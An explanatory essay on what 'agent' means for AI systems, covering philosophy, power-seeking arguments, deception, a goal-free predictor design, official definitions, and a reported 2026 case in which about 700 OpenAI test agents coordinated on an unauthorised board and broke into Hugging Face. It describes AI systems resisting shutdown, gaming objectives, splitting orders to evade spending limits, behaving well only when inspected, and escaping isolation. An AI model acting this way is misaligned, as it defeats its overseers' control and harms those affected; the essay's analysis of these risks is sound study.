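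The broad causal sense of "agent" can't support the argument. As van Lier explains, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define an agent as a system that starts a change in its environment or exerts power on it. They accept that this definition doesn't distinguish a person called Jan from an earthquake. An earthquake has no aims to frustrate, so nobody wrongs it by reinforcing a bridge. Defining an agent as something that senses and acts doesn't help either, because a thermostat does both, and we don't wrong it by opening a window. When an airline advertises its new booking program as an "agent", it is claiming that the program can act on the world, which is equally true of systems with no interests to protect.

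## Which AI dangers depend on a system being an agent?

An airline's booking program can do plenty of harm even if it has no interests that could be harmed. It could misread a date and strand a family, help a thief who has stolen a password, or learn to mislead customers because doing so sells tickets. Only the last of these dangers has much to do with agency beyond the broad causal sense.

The dangers attributed to agency don't all involve the same kind of agent, though people who assess AI risks often treat agency as a single source of danger. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, lists five groups under "agency": goal-directedness, deception, situational awareness (such as noticing that one is being tested), self-proliferation (making copies of oneself) and persuasion. It lists autonomy, meaning that a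 system acts without full human supervision, separately. Even a leaflet can persuade people without sensing or aiming at anything, and a computer virus copies itself between machines by a fixed routine. It is more informative to take each danger separately and ask what capabilities a system needs, at a minimum, to cause it.

### Harm without a goal

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals were using to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted how much each patient would cost, and the hospitals treated a high cost as a sign of great need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients got lower scores. The researchers calculated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients getting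 extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program only produced scores, and it did harm on this scale because hospitals acted on them. We can explain the result without supposing that the program had a goal.

Misuse doesn't require a system to have much agency either. If a swindler uses a chatbot to write a thousand letters from fake grandchildren, the intentions are all his. Institutions can even lose control of important decisions to systems that never sought control. A bank that lets a program approve loans, and later dismisses the staff who used to check them, has given the program power over its customers. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, expect that as such systems spread, people will collectively have less power to make decisions, and power will become concentrated in a few hands.

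Goals begin to matter with *specification gaming*, in which a system meets its stated objective in an easier way that nobody intended. Suppose the purchasing program ordered 400 chairs because it misread "40". A spending limit would prevent this ordinary accident. Now suppose the firm told the program to keep complaints about broken chairs at zero, and it bought ten chairs for every employee. With a spending limit in place, the program might rent chairs instead or take down the complaints form. The firm gets the same bill in both cases, but only a program pursuing a goal will look for a way around the limit.

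### Six systems and four senses

The table below applies four senses of "agent" to six systems. It omits reflective agency because hardly anyone claims that any of these systems has it. The protein-structure predictor is a program like AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The predictor in the last row is a proposed system that would answer questions without pursuing any goal.

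| System | Broad causal | Sense-and-act | Goal-directed | Intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Protein-structure predictor | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| Video recommender | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Chatbot without tools | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Tool-using AI agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Predictor built to have no goals | Yes | Disputed | No, if the design works | No, if the design works |

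The thermostat adjusts to an open window but fails Kenton and colleagues' rewiring test. Chai and Railton allow that a similar device, a light switch that responds to movement, has the most basic form of agency. It is disposed to start a fixed response to a stimulus, but they don't think this is very significant.

The *protein-structure predictor* receives a sequence and produces a shape. This counts as sensing and acting on the loosest reading of the textbook definition, but as neither on Franklin and Graesser's stricter definition, because the shape doesn't normally affect which sequence the system receives next. The same question applies to the predictor in the last row, and people could easily change the answer by letting its predictions determine what they ask it next.

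Whether a video recommender has goals depends on how its developers trained it. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook describes a neural network that learns by reinforcement to maximise viewing time. He rates it high on goal-directedness, low to moderate on autonomy because it acts only when a user turns up, and very low on ability to reflect on its goals. A recommender trained only to predict clicks from old records would fail Butlin's test, though it might pass Kenton and colleagues' test if we include its retraining. Chan and colleagues note that even simple predictors can, depending on their training, shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

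A *chatbot without tools* can affect the world only through its readers. Dung and Butlin disagree about whether learning to predict text gives such a chatbot a goal. Most chatbots have also been trained partly by reinforcement, which strengthens the case that they have goals. The entries under "intentional" for the chatbot and the *tool-using AI agent* are disputed because philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs and desires.

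All six systems are agents in the broad causal sense, and none is an undisputed agent in the intentional sense. Neither column is therefore much help in identifying the dangerous systems with a single yes-or-no question.

### Power as a means

The best-known argument that depends on agency concerns AI systems that seek power. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed it well before the current generation of chatbots. In outline, it runs as follows:

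1. Developers will build systems that pursue goals by making plans, using a good model of the world.
2. For a wide range of goals, a system is more likely to succeed if it has more resources, if nobody switches it off and if nobody changes its goals.
3. A capable planner will tend to discover this and act on it, unless its goals or its training give it a reason not to.
4. Such systems will therefore tend to seek power over their surroundings, including over people, even if nobody asked them to.

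Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). As a simplified example, suppose an AI system can either let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we rank the ten outcomes at random, the best one will be among the nine in 90% of cases. So a system that plans perfectly and has a randomly chosen goal will usually avoid being switched off, even if the goal isn't about survival.

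Developers don't choose goals at random, and they can try to train a system to accept being switched off. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow finds that even random desires would favour only some of the behaviour on Bostrom's list, chiefly preserving one's desires and keeping one's options open. He thinks this at best weakly supports the prediction of catastrophe. The scope of the goal matters too, since a program whose only goal is to book one flight by noon would have little use for a data centre.

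The argument is more worrying if developers can't reliably give a system the goals they intend. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can fail. In *goal misspecification*, the stated goal permits something its author would never have accepted, like a law with a loophole. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the stated goal is fine, but the system learns a different one that produces the same behaviour during training and testing. The paper also describes a third problem, which is that the best strategy for a system that really is maximising its reward is to seize control of whatever delivers the reward, if it can, and then protect itself so that the reward keeps coming.

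The argument depends on a system selecting actions for what they lead to, many steps ahead. It doesn't require the system to be conscious. A chess program gives up a pawn for a better position without feeling the loss. The argument doesn't require reasons in Davidson's sense either. If a system copies itself to another server whenever its operators prepare to shut it down, they have the same problem whether or not its inner states count as beliefs.

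Dung uses his five dimensions to ask which features make power-seeking more dangerous. He assumes that we should worry about power-seeking if AI systems become intelligent enough and develop agency, though he admits this is controversial. Some goal-directedness is necessary, because a system with no goals won't systematically accumulate power. Planning matters because disempowering humanity would probably take many steps. Autonomy and efficacy matter because if a system needs people to prompt it or to act for it, they can stop doing so.

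Dung is less sure how intentionality affects risk. A system that can reflect on its goals and revise them may be harder to predict and control. But he cites an argument by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon that reflective systems may be less prone to dangerous power-seeking, presumably because such a system might conclude that its goal isn't worth pursuing.

Dung thinks a system with low autonomy or low efficacy could still be dangerous. People could use it to suppress or kill others. It might cause massive harm by deceiving the people it talks to, and it might in time find ways to become more autonomous and effective. His suggestion that a prompt-dependent system can't keep amassing resources by itself is weaker now than when he made it. In 2023 a prompt usually produced one reply, but a single instruction can now set off many hours of work without further prompts.

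### Misleading people

Deception seems to require a more demanding kind of agent, because philosophers usually define it as intentionally causing someone to believe something that the deceiver believes is false. If language models have no beliefs or intentions, then they never deceive anyone in this sense, even when they mislead people.

Safety researchers often avoid this result by redefining "deception". Peter Park and colleagues, in *AI Deception* (2023), define it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Chai and Railton put "deceptive" in quotation marks and use it for behaviour that produces misleading information non-accidentally, for example so that a system seems to pass a test and avoids limits on what it can do. These definitions require something like a goal, but they don't require the system to believe what it writes is false.

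One can weaken the definition further. Some orchids look and smell so much like female bees that male bees try to mate with them. This resemblance evolved because flowers that fooled more bees left more offspring, not because any orchid was trying to fool a bee. A chatbot could become misleading in a similar way. If the people who rate its answers during training prefer confident ones, training will favour confident answers, including some false ones. The chatbot need not be pursuing any goal when it gives them.

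The difference between a chatbot that resembles the orchid and one that is pursuing a goal is still useful. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer that she can't have a refund, and she quotes the rule that entitles her to one. If the chatbot has merely learned a phrase that usually ends such conversations, it may repeat the phrase or give in. If it is trying to save the airline money, it may invent another obstacle, and it might behave perfectly whenever it detects that an inspector is asking. Inspectors would have to test the two chatbots differently because only the second has a goal and plans how to reach it. Whether it also has an intention in Davidson's sense seems to matter more for blame than for inspection.

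In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest sorting a chatbot's falsehoods by asking it the same question many times, which doesn't require settling what it believes. If the false answers vary widely, the chatbot is probably making things up. If it always gives the same false answer, it may have picked up an error from its training data. A chatbot playing a deceptive character may also repeat a false answer, but it should change that answer with the situation, because a deceiver has to take account of whom it is talking to.

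### When everything is an agent

In the broad causal sense, even a kettle is an agent. The sense-and-act definition excludes kettles but still includes thermostats. Both definitions include the systems that could do serious damage, but neither helps a firm decide which systems to inspect first.

Chan and colleagues deal with this by not defining agents at all. They describe four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

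- *Underspecification* is the degree to which the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- *Directness of impact* is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- *Long-term planning* is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in order to achieve a goal, or makes predictions about the distant future.

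A person who uses a search engine to survey the research on a subject types the queries, chooses what to read, follows up the references and writes the survey. With a more agentic system, she names the subject, and the system finds the works and compiles the survey. She no longer has to say which papers are relevant, and may no longer be able to.

This comparison reflects one of Chan and colleagues' sources, the economic theory of principals and agents. In that theory, a principal delegates a task to an agent, and problems arise because the two have different information and incentives. Chan and colleagues treat people as the principals and AI systems as the agents. They want to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, which they think is increasingly untrue of systems that learn.

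Their scheme fits the survey well but factory robots less well. They say that many such robots are highly autonomous but "do not have agency", because they work only inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. Yet a welding robot affects the world directly, and it acts as if its makers had designed it for a particular objective. If agency is a matter of degree, it seems more natural to say that the robot has some agency, but not a kind that lets it affect people outside the factory in unexpected ways.

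The four characteristics also don't include how much damage a system could do. A purchasing program with a $500 monthly limit and one with access to a firm's entire account could score the same on all four. An inspector would need to ask separately how much each program can spend.

Even so, the scheme has proved practical. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic products, notes that no definition of an agent is widely accepted and uses the four characteristics instead of choosing among the older definitions. Developers disclosed a formal safety policy for only 19.4% of the systems in the index and reported external safety evaluations for fewer than 10%. Collecting these figures did not require deciding whether any of the products acts for reasons.

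Some critics worry that calling software an agent excuses the people behind it from responsibility. Chan and colleagues reply that we can hold principals responsible for what their agents do, as when courts hold an employer liable for negligently hiring someone who then causes harm. They think it is riskier to rule out AI agency from the start, since we might then fail to notice when we are handing over our own agency.

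### "Not really an agent"

Someone who counts only intentional agents as agents can hold that AI systems have no desires, and so can't desire power, without dismissing warnings about AI agents as confused. Hattiangadi, for example, denies that AI systems are agents but still worries that people will trust them too much.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds explain how a chatbot could act dangerously to preserve itself without wanting to survive. In their view, a chatbot that pleads not to be switched off is playing a character who wants to survive, because its training data contains many such characters, including robots in science fiction. They find this somewhat reassuring, but warn against taking much comfort in it. If the chatbot can send emails or use a bank account, then in playing someone desperate to survive it may do what a desperate person would do, with the same consequences.

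The same paper gives some reason to think that role play differs from having a goal of one's own. A chatbot can play many characters and often switches between them when the conversation changes. So rewording a chatbot's instructions might stop it if it is playing a part, but would be a poor safeguard against a system that pursues the same goal in every conversation. Engineers should therefore care about the difference, but they can't use it to show that a system is harmless.

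Crook argues that failing to recognise agency can contribute to harm. We tend to notice agents by their bodies, by movements they start themselves, and by signs that they persist over time and pursue goals. A runner who meets a growling stray dog recognises an agent at once and goes round it. A recommender system has no body and responds only when someone uses it, so it doesn't trigger the same caution. But it learns quickly, adapts to each user and pursues its objective effectively, the same features that make other agents hard to deal with.

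Crook applies this to people who spend more time watching videos than they would like. Suppose a student has decided, on reflection, to pass an exam, and a recommender earns reward for every minute she watches instead of studying. Crook calls the recommender *adversarial* towards her if it behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on her acting against her considered goals, even if it doesn't know about the exam. He adds two conditions for its agency profile to help explain the harm. She would have been better off if the system had lacked its goal-directed abilities, and also if she had recognised what she was dealing with.

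There is fairly good evidence that recommenders contribute to excessive watching. The evidence that recognition would help is much weaker, as Crook admits. It comes mainly from studies in which people reacted differently to a system depending on what the experimenters called it. Knowing what a system is for also doesn't always change behavior, since many people know what slot machines are for and keep playing. Still, his proposal is easy to test, for example by telling some users that the program is learning how to keep them watching and seeing whether they stop sooner.

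### A predictor without goals

If the danger comes from goals and planning, developers could try to build a powerful system without them. Bengio and colleagues define agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, and they propose a *Scientist AI* that would be intelligent without it. Its world model would produce theories that explain the available data, and a second part would answer questions by calculating how probable each answer is given those theories. Developers would not train the system to please people or to bring about any outcome.

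Scientists could use such a system to generate hypotheses and design experiments. It could also help researchers build more intelligent systems safely, or serve as a *guardrail* for an AI agent. Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant proposes to open a valve. The Scientist AI estimates the probability that opening it will cause serious harm, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds the limit the plant's operators have set. The guardrail would have to give an honest estimate, so Bengio and colleagues want it to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it.

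One objection is that predictions also change the world. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing next month if the published forecast is low or if no forecast is published. If the forecast is high, depositors rush to take out their money and the chance rises to 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would then each match the resulting chance of failure, but the 99% forecast would score better on the usual measure, squared error. Its average error would be about 0.01 (0.99 × 0.01), compared with about 0.05 (0.05 × 0.95) for the 5% forecast. If training rewarded the system for how accurate its forecasts were after publication, it would tend to learn to forecast the failure and so cause it. The system would be goal-directed by Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would make a different forecast if its forecasts had different effects.

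Bengio and colleagues anticipate this, using the example of a forecast that influences an election. They would train the system on an objective that doesn't depend on how its answers affect the world. They would also ask it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. For the bank, the answer would then be 5%. Another copy of the system could also check each answer and withhold any that would influence events in ways that breach ethical guidelines.

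This is a good reply to the worry about hidden goals, but predictions would still have effects. Publishing the 5% forecast, for example, may calm depositors who were about to panic. The system would remain an agent in the broad causal sense, and could do the kind of harm that the hospitals' scores did. It would also be less useful, because a bank regulator may want to know what will happen *after* she publishes the forecast, which the system doesn't predict.

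Users could also supply the goals that the design leaves out. One might ask the system which action is most likely to make him rich, have a script carry out the answer, and repeat this every minute. The system would still only be predicting, but combined with the user and the script it would form a capable planner. The design therefore protects better against a system developing its own goals than against users giving it goals.

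Bengio and colleagues call the Scientist AI "safe by design", though elsewhere they claim only that their methods would reduce the risk of agency emerging. They also expect more computing power to make it safer by bringing it closer to the single best solution that its training would have. In 2025 the Scientist AI was a research plan. Whether a system can become very good at understanding the world without learning to pursue anything is partly an empirical question, and we can't settle it just by defining agency.

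### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill in computer security broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

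Hugging Face's engineers could tell that they had been harmed without this explanation. Something had got into their systems, and they had to shut it out and repair the damage, as they would have after an attack by human criminals or a virus. The broad causal sense of "agent" is enough to describe this harm. The sense-and-act definition adds a reason to look at what the agents could reach, because a program can't break into systems it can't contact.

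The motive is useful if we treat the agents as goal-directed, because different goals lead to different predictions. If the agents were trying to get the answers, hiding the answers elsewhere should have redirected the attack. If they were trying to understand the scorer, a full explanation of the scoring should have removed much of their incentive to attack. Researchers could test both predictions in a sealed simulation. METR's explanation can be true in this predictive sense even if the agents had no beliefs or desires.

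Davidson would also ask whether the agents' desire to understand the scorer, and their belief that a break-in would help, caused them to break in. Their messages to each other are evidence about this, but may leave out a cause. Some agents may have joined because others' messages prompted them to, so the 700 may not all have had the same reason. It isn't obvious whether there were 700 agents or one large one. Someone who tested each program alone might have missed what they did together.

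Another possible explanation is that the programs were only playing hackers, a natural role in a security test. The harm to Hugging Face would have been the same, but the explanation matters for prevention. If the programs were playing a role, a different description of the test might have stopped the attack, whereas programs trying to understand the scorer would probably have continued.

So whichever definition we use, the immediate response should be to contain the agents, close the route they used and tell those affected. The longer-term response should depend on whether the agents were pursuing a goal. If the intrusion was an accident like misreading "40", repairing the barrier might be enough. If they were pursuing a goal, they or their successors may find another gap, so developers also have to change the training and tests that encourage such goals. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite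 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement training of its latest models for two weeks. Such a pause makes more sense if the problem was partly what the models had learned to pursue.

Whether the agents had intentions would matter most if someone proposed to blame them. OpenAI built the agents and ran the test, and on Chan and colleagues' view, calling the programs agents does not reduce OpenAI's responsibility.

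## How do laws and official definitions draw the line?

A law on AI needs a definition that companies can apply to their own products and that a judge can apply if a company gets it wrong. Beliefs and intentions are hard to use in such a definition because philosophers disagree about whether chatbots have any. Drafters therefore rely on features that an inspector can check, such as what a system produces, which parts it has and how closely people supervise it. Their definitions of "AI system" are close to the sense-and-act meaning of "agent", while most of their newer definitions of "AI agent" describe goal-directed agency.

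### The European definition and its relatives

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Apart from the inference requirement, this is nearly the textbook definition of an agent in computing. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, so it treats a program that books flights like any other AI system.

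Recital 12 of the AI Act's explanatory preamble calls for a definition closely aligned with the work of international organisations. The drafters took most of the wording from the OECD, an association of mainly wealthy democracies, which had revised its definition in November 2023. The OECD adds in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in how autonomous they are and how far they adapt after release, whereas the Act requires a system to have some autonomy to count as an AI system.

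The definition in American federal law is close to the OECD's earlier definition, from 2019. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The European text instead refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that developers encode explicit objectives directly, for example as a reward to maximise. Implicit objectives can arise from training data or from the system's interaction with its environment, and people may deduce them from its behaviour.

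This comes close to Dennett's way of attributing goals. A European regulator can therefore say a system has an objective that nobody gave it. The American phrase fits less well when a system has learned a different goal from the one its developers set, although such a system would presumably still count as AI because its developers did set a goal.

The American wording may soon change. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that his science adviser has 60 days to propose a legal definition. Until Congress changes the law, the new term covers the same systems as the old one, presumably including spam filters.

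### What autonomy and inference exclude

The Act's autonomy requirement excludes very few systems. Under the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, only systems designed to work entirely under manual control fail it. A system that answers a question typed in by a person is autonomous enough if nobody specified the exact answer. A chatbot therefore qualifies easily, and a pocket calculator seems to qualify too. Formosa and colleagues use "autonomy" in a far more demanding sense, which requires an agent to reflect critically on its own values. Under the Act, a system "may" also keep learning after release, but it doesn't have to.

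The inference requirement excludes much more. The Act doesn't cover programs that only carry out rules people wrote, so an ordinary thermostat is excluded. It would probably cover a heating controller that has learned from past evenings what time a family comes home. The European Commission uses an email spam filter trained on messages that people have labelled as a standard example of an AI system. It excludes a chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions with a formula its programmers wrote.

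If asked whether the chess program or the spam filter is an agent, many philosophers would give the opposite answer. They often use the chess program as an example of a system to which it is useful to attribute goals, and Butlin lists spam filters among the systems that have none. The European definition therefore depends more on how a system arrives at its outputs than on whether it is trying to achieve anything.

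The chess exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. They count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, though human experts supplied the knowledge in them, and they list searching among the techniques by which a system can infer. Some of the other exclusions depend on how simple or old a method is. The guidelines exclude a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's, as well as certain uses of logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating probabilities. They also treat many years of established use as a sign that a system does only "basic data processing". On one reading, a system that scores hospital patients by a simple regression could fall outside the definition, although its scores might do the same harm as the biased ones that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

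The guidelines also explain how the same program can produce different kinds of output. Suppose a program suggests which candidate a firm should hire. Its output is a recommendation if a manager weighs the suggestion, but a decision if the firm sends the job offer automatically. As with Franklin and Graesser's two spell checkers, only the program's connection to its surroundings is different.

A broad definition does limited harm here because it only determines which systems the Act could apply to. The Commission expects the Act to impose no obligations on the vast majority of AI systems. Duties depend mostly on what people use a system for, so a program that ranks job applicants can be subject to strict rules while a more agentic one that plays video games is subject to none.

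### Official definitions of an AI agent

In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards body, asked for advice on the security of AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes AI agent systems as capable of "planning and taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments". They consist of at least one generative model, which produces text or other content, and software that gives the model tools for "discretionary actions". The request covers only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and excludes chatbots that nobody has set up to act autonomously.

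NIST defines an AI agent system by its parts, which makes the definition easy to apply but excludes some capable planners. Suppose a power company uses reinforcement learning to train a system that schedules its generators a week ahead. The system may plan further ahead than most products on the market, and Butlin would count it as an agent. But it isn't an AI agent system by NIST's description, because it has no generative model.

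Singapore published a framework for agentic AI in the same month. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* reports that the framework describes agents as AI systems that can "plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives", usually with some independence in planning and acting. One example is searching the web, and Computer Weekly adds updating customer databases and processing payments. A research assistant that reads fifty websites and writes a summary would therefore be an agent under this framework. It might fall outside NIST's request, because reading a website doesn't normally change it. The first International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of experts published in January 2025, similarly emphasises plans, goals and tasks with several steps.

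The newest American definition, from three federal bodies, dates from October 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines "SI agents" as systems that take in information from their surroundings and "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal". Read literally, this covers a thermostat set to 20 degrees. The next sentence narrows it by adding that such systems *typically* contain a generative model with tools, and the advice is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks. The definition omits planning, which NIST mentioned in January.

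NIST's web page *Agentic AI* defines agentic systems as ones that make decisions independently, learn from interactions, adapt to changing environments and show "goal-driven behavior". The program that orders office chairs does not learn from one day to the next, so it may not qualify. A recommender that keeps adjusting to what people watch meets more of these conditions, though it is doubtful whether it shows the "independent reasoning" that the page also mentions.

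The table applies these definitions to three systems discussed earlier. It treats the European and American definitions of AI as if they defined an agent, to show which sense of "agent" they resemble.

| Definition | Video recommender | Chatbot without tools | Tool-using agent | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it learned from data | Yes | Yes | Sense-and-act, plus inference |
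| US statute | Yes | Probably | Yes | Sense-and-act |
| NIST, January request | No | No | Yes, if it can make lasting changes | Goal-directed |
| Singapore's framework | Normally not | No | Yes | Goal-directed |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October | Yes, on a literal reading | Doubtful | Yes | Sense-and-act, plus a goal |
| NIST, website | Doubtful | Doubtful | Only if it keeps learning | Goal-directed |

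The American statute probably covers the chatbot, but this is uncertain because the excerpted list of outputs includes predictions, recommendations and decisions but not content, which the OECD added to its own definition in 2023. None of the definitions requires a system to have beliefs, desires or reasons, and all are narrower than the broad causal sense of "agent".

### Uninstructed actions

NIST, NSA and CISA also define an incident without mentioning intentions. A *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's limits, including unstated ones. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The agencies give unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders as possible examples.

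If the purchasing program finds that its $500 limit applies to each order and splits a $5,000 purchase into ten orders, this could well be a control incident, whether the program was evading the limit or had misunderstood it. If a thief hides an instruction on a supplier's website telling the program to split the purchase, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so they don't consider it the primary cause of a control incident. The firm has to fix different things in the two cases, even though it loses the same amount of money.

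The definition still assumes more than the broad causal sense. No one would call a flood's effects uninstructed, because a flood can't follow instructions. In their advice, the agencies go further and treat agents as goal-directed. They tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, and to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy its own model. This advice would be strange for a program whose only fault was misreading numbers. The definition also fits the intrusion into Hugging Face, regardless of why the agents attacked.

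### Which products get watched

The number of systems an industry survey documents depends heavily on its criteria for inclusion. The first AI Agent Index used Chan and colleagues' four characteristics and documented 67 systems. The next edition, published in February 2026, documented 30. Its compilers required a product to have enough agency, but they also looked for public or commercial importance and practical features such as public availability.

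The smaller number does not mean that there were fewer agents. The index's conditions for inclusion are reasonable for people with limited time who want to describe the products that matter most to the public, but they leave out any system that a company uses only internally, however agentic it is. Someone who treated the index as a register of dangerous agents would miss the agents that OpenAI was still testing when they broke into Hugging Face. The October guidance, by contrast, is written for training and evaluation.

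Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose to describe agents by four dimensions instead of admitting or excluding them:

- *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction or control.
- *Efficacy* is the capacity to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it.
- *Goal complexity* is the capacity to form or pursue complicated goals, for instance by breaking them into smaller ones.
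- *Generality* is the range of tasks and settings in which the system can operate.

A driverless taxi would score high on autonomy and efficacy but low on generality, while a chatbot without tools would score nearly the reverse. The taxi's regulator can list most of what might go wrong, such as collisions and blocked ambulances, and test for it on a track. Nobody can write a comparable list for a general agent with a browser and a bank account, so its overseers may have to limit what it can reach and watch what it does. Dung's five dimensions leave out generality, though it seems at least as useful to a regulator as intentionality, which he includes.

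### Can a regulator limit agency itself?

Regulators can use a profile to see which systems need attention, but three of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions largely measure what a system can do, so limiting them would also limit its usefulness. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) hope to avoid this problem by measuring agency separately from intelligence. They propose three dimensions as a starting point.

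*Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking people. *Goal persistence* is how far it keeps pursuing a goal after its first attempts fail. If three airline websites crash in a row, a persistent booking program tries to find another way to buy the ticket, while a less persistent one reports the problem and stops.

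Boddy and Joseph want to control these properties with "agency sliders". They build on work from 2024 by Yida Chen and colleagues, who trained probes to find a chatbot's internal estimates of its user's age, gender, education and social class, and then let users change those estimates. An agency slider would work in a similar way:

1. The operator chooses a target between −1 and 1, say for persistence.
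2. A probe reads the model's internal activity and estimates its current persistence.
3. A second probe supplies a direction *v* in which to push that activity, and the software replaces the activity *h* at certain layers of the model with *h* + *αv*.
4. The software adjusts *α*, the strength of the push, until the first probe's estimate reaches the target.

A push of strength 1 would change the first probe's raw score by one standard deviation on a fixed set of tasks, so that settings would be comparable between models. If this worked, regulators could require tests before release and set lower limits for sensitive uses. Insurers could charge more for more agentic systems. Governments could also forbid developing systems above a certain level, much as some people have proposed capping the computing power used in training.

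Boddy and Joseph's short paper contains no experiments, and it is unclear whether agency can be separated from ability in this way. They define persistence to include adapting one's strategy. A weak model may stop after three crashes because it can't find another approach, and it would then appear less persistent than a more capable model that is equally inclined to keep going. Independence has the same problem, since making reasonable assumptions takes intelligence. Everitt and colleagues compare what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow. Their method might help, but it requires measuring those abilities first, which is much harder for running a business than for stacking blocks.

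Rigid preferences are also an odd sign of agency, since on accounts of reflective agency, the ability to revise one's preferences makes one more of an agent. Boddy and Joseph use rigidity to gauge how hard it would be for people to redirect a system, and the dimension makes sense for that purpose. They suggest low rigidity for agents that run critical infrastructure, so that people can still control them. But an agent that easily gives up its preferences for its operator might also give them up for an attacker who hides instructions in an email.

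A limit on computing power is easier to enforce than a limit on agency, because an inspector can estimate computing power from hardware and running time. To enforce a limit on agency, the inspector would have to trust the accuracy of probes. Limits on access would still be needed, because a program with every agency slider at its lowest setting could still empty a bank account by misreading a number.

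### Moral agents without minds

Calling a program an agent may suggest that it can do wrong. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders accepted this in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They treat agency as relative to a level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer takes into account. Their loosest definition includes earthquakes. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, summarise a more demanding level, at which an agent interacts with its environment, works without direct outside control, and learns from past interactions. They point out that this list leaves out goals, which they add in their own account of agentic systems.

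Floridi and Sanders then call an agent a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind or feelings. They hold that a program can be accountable for harm, as its source, without being responsible in the way that makes a person deserve blame. The appropriate response, in their view, is to repair, disconnect or delete the program.

In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but not Moral Agents* (2006), Deborah Johnson argued that moral agency requires mental states, particularly an intention to act. She doesn't regard computers as morally neutral tools, because their designers build purposes into them, and those purposes combine with what the users want. A bank's loan program may therefore be unjust, but the people who designed and used it are the ones who acted.

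Both sides could agree to repair a harmful loan program or switch it off, but they disagree about who or what to examine next. Floridi and Sanders can identify a wrong even when no human did anything blameworthy, as might happen when many people each make a small, reasonable contribution. On Johnson's account, it is harder to blame the machine without also examining the people behind it. But one can criticise a system's effects without calling it a moral agent, just as one can criticise an unjust tax.

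Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, distinguishes beings that can act wrongly from those that can also be responsible for what they do. A small child who bites his brother perhaps does something wrong without being fully responsible. Semler argues that a machine could in principle meet both standards, even without consciousness, but that existing AI systems meet neither because they lack mental states and so can't act intentionally. She wrote before some of the relevant experiments on models' inner states, such as the one on planning rhymes. But she also argues that existing systems respond poorly to moral reasons, and better evidence that they have beliefs would not answer that objection.

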